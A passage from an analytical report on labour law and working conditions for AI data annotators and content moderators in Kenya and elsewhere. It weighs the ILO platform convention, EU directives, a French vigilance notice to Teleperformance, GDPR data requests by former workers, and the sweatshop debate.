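The convention does less for pay. It guarantees the minimum wage only to employees, and governments need only consider extending that guarantee to the self-employed. Ius Laboris' *ILO adopts global standard on platform work* (2026) points out that the convention also does not presume that platform workers are employees. Annotators on microtask platforms could therefore remain self-employed, with no minimum wage.

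Whether the convention covers a BPO's staff depends partly on how the BPO uses software. Under the convention's definition, a digital labour platform uses automated decision-making systems to organise or facilitate work that a client requests. A BPO might qualify if its software assigns files and scores annotators, but might not if supervisors hand out tasks. If moderators work through Facebook's own software, Meta could arguably be the platform and the BPO its intermediary. But a lead firm that only sends files and instructions looks more like a client, and the convention places no duties on clients. Governments may also exclude limited categories of platforms or workers from the convention. The Philippines and Karnataka have exempted outsourcing companies from labour rules before.

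The convention mostly strengthens the law of the place where people work. Under Article 19, that law should "preferably" govern their terms, which could help an annotator in Manila resist a contract that sends every dispute to California. De Stefano argues that such clauses also conflict with the article on remedies, since few people can afford to pursue a small claim abroad. But a country only has to apply the convention to platforms that operate, and people who work, in its territory, so if Kenya ratifies and Ghana doesn't, a platform can still recruit in Ghana. Eurofound's *Adoption of ILO Convention No. 193* (2026) describes a duty on governments to cooperate internationally, but the convention's articles contain none.

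### Two European directives

Under the EU's Platform Work Directive, a person is presumed to be an employee if the facts suggest that a platform controls and directs their work, unless the platform proves otherwise. The directive also limits automated management, for example by banning platforms from processing data about a worker's emotional state. It applies to work performed in the EU, wherever the platform is based, so a Parisian platform has no duties under it to an annotator in Madagascar.

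The directive could slightly encourage offshoring. If it raises the cost of labelling in France but not in Madagascar, a client that needs French-speaking annotators has one more reason to hire them in Madagascar. The wage gap was already large, however, so clients that still buy labels in France presumably have other reasons.

Due diligence laws put duties on the buyer. The EU's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive, adopted in 2024, requires large companies to look for human-rights abuses in their supply chains and to prevent or remedy them. GIZ describes the directive in its original form, but EU legislators agreed in December 2025 to cut it back:

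- It now applies to companies with more than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in turnover, up from 1,000 employees and €450 million. A company from outside the EU qualifies if its turnover in the EU exceeds €1.5 billion.
- The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover. Under the 2024 version, each country had to set a maximum of at least 5%.
- The EU dropped its common rules on compensation, so a victim's right to sue depends on national law.

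Meta, Google and Microsoft earn far more in Europe than the directive's €1.5 billion threshold, so it should still cover them, including for work their contractors do in Kenya. But companies can now rely on reasonably available information when they look for risks. The checking work for one voice assistant passed through six countries, and a lead firm in a supply chain like that could plausibly argue that it had no such information about the annotators.

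GIZ also notes that supply-chain laws depend on inspectors being able to find a physical worksite, and don't require companies to disclose task logs or pay rates. Norway's law lets people ask a company how it deals with labour risks and requires an answer within three weeks, but the answer need not include pay per task. Participants in GIZ's African consultation knew little about the EU directive, which limits its effect because regulators in Europe are unlikely to hear about abuses in Nairobi unless somebody there complains.

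### The French notice to Teleperformance

France's duty of vigilance law covers French companies with at least 5,000 employees in France or 10,000 worldwide. They must publish and carry out a plan to prevent serious abuses at their subsidiaries and regular subcontractors. If a company doesn't comply within three months of a formal notice, unions and campaign groups can ask a court to order it to do so. Victims can claim damages if they prove that a breach of these duties harmed them.

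CGT-FAPT's *Mise en demeure de Teleperformance sur le devoir de vigilance* (2026) announces such a notice, dated 9 September, which the French union sent with two Kenyan groups, The Oversight Lab and the Data Labelers Association. They want Teleperformance to rewrite its plan so that it protects people who annotate data for AI as well as those who moderate social media.

Mercy Mutemi, who heads The Oversight Lab, told Radio France Internationale (RFI) that Teleperformance recruited foreigners for their languages and told immigration officials that the recruits had come for training. Workers without valid papers were then afraid to complain, according to the interview, which allAfrica republished. *Kenya : un internationalisme concret*, on the activist site Afriques en Lutte, adds that the company deducted social insurance contributions from wages but paid them late or not at all, and that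 moderators who saw the company psychologist risked missing their targets. Teleperformance did not respond to RFI, and no court has tested these allegations.

The three months end on about 9 December 2026. RFI calls this the first European case against a data company over a subsidiary, but Teleperformance has received a vigilance notice before. The campaign group Sherpa and the international federation UNI Global Union sent the earlier one, and the company responded by promising a fuller plan, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Formal notice sent to Teleperformance re compliance with duty of vigilance law*. UNI and four French unions later complained to the PCN français, which handles disputes in France under the OECD's guidelines for multinationals. It accepted the complaint in June 2020 but abandoned mediation that November. Teleperformance signed a global agreement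 with UNI in 2022. The legal pressure may have contributed, although no court had ordered the company to do anything.

A court victory might also change little. In 2023, in the first judgment on the merits under the law, a Paris court ordered the postal company La Poste to map its risks properly but let it choose how to deal with them. The law does not bind Meta or TikTok, which have used Teleperformance's moderators, and a client could avoid it by hiring a contractor that isn't French. Still, Teleperformance employs more than 400,000 people and could pay damages that a company like Sama could not.

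### Five requests for personal data

Workers can't easily enforce a contract if they don't have a copy. In *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions*, Tighanimine, Pidoux and colleagues (2026) tested whether workers could use European privacy law to get a copy. Five former workers, most of them moderators, asked their old employers for their personal data between November 2024 and March 2025. Three had worked for Teleperformance in Kenya and two for Sama. The study lists the Sama workers under Nigeria, but their contracts were with Sama's Kenyan subsidiary and set their pay in Kenyan shillings.

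The GDPR entitles people to a copy of the personal data an organisation holds about them, normally within a month. The researchers treat employment contracts, payslips and appraisals as personal data, and they cite a French court ruling in support. It is less clear whether the GDPR applies to a job in Nairobi. The researchers argue that it does because Teleperformance has its headquarters in Paris, Sama had an office in the Netherlands, and both companies moved personal data into or out of Europe.

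The argument for applying the GDPR is stronger when it rests on a company's European offices than when it rests on data crossing the EU's border. Article 3 covers processing "in the context of the activities" of an establishment in the EU, even if the processing takes place elsewhere. It has no general rule covering everyone whose data crosses the border. If Teleperformance's Paris office helped to manage Kenyan staff records, the GDPR could well apply to those records. Sama would be a harder case if its Dutch office played no part in employing moderators. Both companies initially replied that Kenyan law applied instead, and no judge has settled the question in these cases.

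| | Employer | Main documents received | Terms they revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker 1 | Teleperformance | Appointment letter | One year, with six months' probation; 30,000 shillings a month |
| Worker 2 | Teleperformance | No contract | None |
| Worker 3 | Teleperformance | Contract and offer letter | Three months, with one month's probation; 36,000 shillings a month |
| Worker 4 | Sama | Contract, offer letter and non-disclosure agreement | One year at first; 40,000 shillings a month plus a 20,000 allowance |
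| Worker 5 | Sama | Contract, non-disclosure agreement and a description of the work | One year at first; same pay as worker 4 |

Teleperformance made the process difficult. Its online form didn't let people request access and a portable copy at the same time, its emails came from a no-reply address, and one link was broken. It sent all three workers a link to their payslips, but two no longer had a password and the third couldn't download the files. It also told one of them that it deletes appraisals, attendance records and camera footage 12 or 20 months after deactivating an employee's account, so anyone who wants those records as evidence has to request them before then.

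Sama sent far more, but its response was incomplete. One worker's non-disclosure agreement was missing a page with eight of its 17 clauses, which Sama supplied after the worker asked again. Kauna Malgwi, one of the two Sama workers, also requested data from Meta and learned that Sama had shared her information with Meta, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *New report alleges that big tech companies tend to be secretive*.

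The documents gave little idea of the work. Worker 1's title was "Swahili customer representative", and recruiters had said the job was only translation, but it also involved moderating posts and training new staff. Sama supplied only one description of tasks, in which it asked the worker to "assist our community" without using the words "content moderation" or warning about traumatic material. An injured worker with such documents would struggle to prove what the employer had asked them to watch.

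The companies kept most of the flexibility for themselves. Teleperformance's documents set a week of 45 to 48 hours and allowed managers to require more. Sama's contracts also required work outside business hours when necessary, without extra pay, and let the company move staff to another country. Bonuses of up to 20% depended on targets that the contracts didn't specify. Sama renewed one person's contract twice for a year, then for one week, then for three months. Its non-disclosure agreement lasted five years after a worker left and covered information about employees, which could make it risky to discuss working conditions with a union.

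These documents are better evidence of what employers promised than interviews are, because the employers supplied them. They don't show how often managers used their powers, although the workers recalled staying until they had cleared every ticket, sometimes after public transport had stopped. Five volunteers can't represent the industry, and the study is presented as a proof of concept. It also covers moderation, so annotators' contracts might differ.

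The study also can't establish that European law made the difference. GIZ treats the right to see the data an organisation holds about you as unique to the GDPR, but Kenya's Data Protection Act grants it too. The companies might have released the same papers under that act, though the GDPR's much larger fines may have made them more willing to answer. Repeating the experiment with half the requests sent under each law could test this.

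### Fairwork's scores for Sama

Fairwork, a research project based at the University of Oxford, scores companies out of ten on pay, conditions, contracts, management and worker representation. Tighanimine and colleagues report that Sama initially met none of Fairwork's thresholds. The company then supplied more evidence and made 24 changes to its policies, which raised its score to 5 in 2023. Its score fell to 3 in the 2024/25 follow-up.

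The first result suggests that outside assessors can persuade a contractor to change its rules. The second suggests that the improvement may not last, though a score can also fall because a company provides less evidence. Sama had promised to make one-year contracts the default, or to match contracts to the length of projects where possible. But clients decide how long projects last, and Fairwork scores the contractor. Fairwork's *In Memory of Ladi Anzaki Olubunmi* (2025), a tribute to a Nigerian moderator who died while working for Teleperformance Kenya, describes contractors as having to deliver high output on tight timelines or risk losing their clients.

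Fairwork can't fine anyone, and lead firms are free to ignore its scores. B Corp certification, a broader label for socially responsible companies, allowed a company to offset poor treatment of workers with good environmental practice, according to GIZ, because it required only an overall score of 80 points out of 200. The organisation behind the label announced minimum standards for each area from 2026.

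### The case for offshore jobs

Even a law that reached every annotator could hurt them if clients responded by buying less of their work. Economists and philosophers have debated the same problem with sweatshops for decades. *In Praise of Cheap Labor* (1997), by the economist Paul Krugman, argued that factory jobs with appalling pay by rich-country standards were still better than the alternatives, such as scavenging on a rubbish dump.

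The philosopher Matt Zwolinski made a moral version of the argument in *Sweatshops, Choice, and Exploitation* (2007). He argues that people who accept a sweatshop job show that they prefer it to their other options, so outsiders who remove it leave them worse off by their own judgement. Defenders of sweatshops add that it seems odd to condemn a company that offers people in a poor country some benefit, but not one that hires nobody there and offers them none.

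Evidence on pay partly supports this defence. The Egyptians surveyed on microtask platforms earned about twice the hourly minimum, and the Teleperformance worker on 30,000 shillings (about $230) a month earned well above Nairobi's minimum for a general labourer. The randomised study of Sama's training programme is better evidence because it compared similar people. It found higher earnings among those who got a job referral as well as training. Okolo and Tano (2024) report in *Moving toward truly responsible AI development in the global AI market* that the Indian organisation Karya pays rural workers 20 times the minimum wage and shares royalties with them. Karya's rates show that some data work can pay far more than local jobs, but not what ordinary contractors would pay, because Karya has a social mission.

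Workers on good hourly rates can still have a low monthly income, as the Egyptians did because they worked short hours. Okolo and Tano note that transfer fees and delayed payments reduce earnings further.

Taking a job also doesn't prove that it is better than the alternatives. Christopher Blattman and Stefan Dercon tested this in *The Impacts of Industrial and Entrepreneurial Work on Income and Health* (2018) by randomly offering factory jobs to some of the Ethiopian applicants. Most of those who took the jobs left within months. After a year the offers had not raised incomes, but they had increased serious health problems. Labelling images is safer than most factory work, so the health result may not apply to it. But the experiment shows that people can accept a job and gain little from it, perhaps because they needed money quickly or didn't know what the work would be like.

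### What the work does to mental health

The clinical evidence mostly concerns moderators. In December 2024 the *Guardian* reported that Ian Kanyanya, a Nairobi psychiatrist, had assessed 144 of the former Facebook moderators involved in the case against Meta and diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) in all of them. They had volunteered for the assessment and were seeking damages, and there was no comparison group, so the diagnoses don't show how common PTSD is in the job.

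Ruth Spence and colleagues provide broader evidence in *Content Moderator Mental Health, Secondary Trauma, and Well-being* (2024), a survey that found more psychological distress among moderators who saw disturbing material more often. A survey at one point in time can't prove that the material caused the distress, but this is the pattern one would expect if it did.

The evidence of harm to annotators is mainly testimony. Michael Geoffrey Asia, a Kenyan, spent eight hours a day labelling pornography frame by frame and then worked a second job writing as a sex chatbot. In *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (Koebler, 2026), he describes insomnia, PTSD and damage to his marriage. Drawing boxes around cars is unlikely to cause the same harm. A proper study would compare annotators who handle disturbing material with colleagues in the same office who don't.

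This evidence matters to Zwolinski's argument because a worker's choice shows a preference only if the worker knows what the job involves. Someone hired to translate Swahili has not chosen to watch violent videos. A rule that made employers describe the material before hiring would be consistent with the case for offshore jobs, because workers who still accepted would be making an informed choice.

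### What annotators ask for

Asia is now secretary general of the Data Labelers Association. According to Koebler, the association wants better pay, better mental health services and benefits, and an end to harsh non-disclosure agreements. Ephantus Kanyugi, another of its leaders, summed up its aims to Arets as "respect and human decency" (*Data Labelers Association speaks up for invisible workers*). None of these demands requires lead firms to move the work out of Kenya.

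Okolo and Tano go further and want American companies to follow US standards on wages and working conditions abroad. If Sama's staff earned $2 of the $12 an hour that the client paid, as former employees said, raising their pay to the US federal minimum of $7.25 would increase the price by 44%. An increase that large carries a much greater risk of job losses than providing counselling or clearer contracts.

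A smaller increase could benefit most workers even if some lost their jobs. Suppose 1,000 annotators earn $300 a month and could earn $200 elsewhere, and their wages make up a sixth of the price the client pays. A 20% raise would add about 3.3% to the price. If orders fell by the same percentage, 33 people would lose $100 a month each, while the other 967 would gain $60. The total gain would be about $58,000 a month and the loss $3,300. Orders would have to fall by 37.5% before the losses outweighed the gains, or by about 17% if those who lost the work found no other job. These totals don't reflect how much each worker needs the job, and those who lose theirs may be the ones who need them most.

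Orders could fall that far if one country acted alone, because clients could buy the same labels in a neighbouring country. Michael Kates describes a similar problem among workers in *The Ethics of Sweatshops and the Limits of Choice* (2015). Each worker may accept poor conditions because somebody else would take the job, even though all of them would prefer a rule that nobody could undercut. For countries competing for data work, a due diligence law that binds the buyer comes closest to such a rule, because the buyer would still have the same duties if it moved the work from Nairobi to Accra.

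Rich-country laws can also destroy offshore jobs. *Centres d'appels* (Hamid, 2026) reports that call centres in North Africa lost thousands of jobs because of a French telemarketing law that took effect on 11 August 2026. But that law removed much of the demand for the work by restricting the calls themselves, whereas a duty to provide counselling or a copy of the contract would add a small cost to work that clients still wanted.

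Workers can sometimes gain bargaining power without losing the work. UNI Global Union's *Implementation agreement with Teleperformance in Kenya sets path for organizing* describes a deal that gave the Kenyan union COWU access to the company's workplaces in 2025. Teleperformance still employed moderators and annotators in Kenya in September 2026. But the French notice that month also accused the company of anti-union practices, and if the accusations are true, joining a union there is still not safe.
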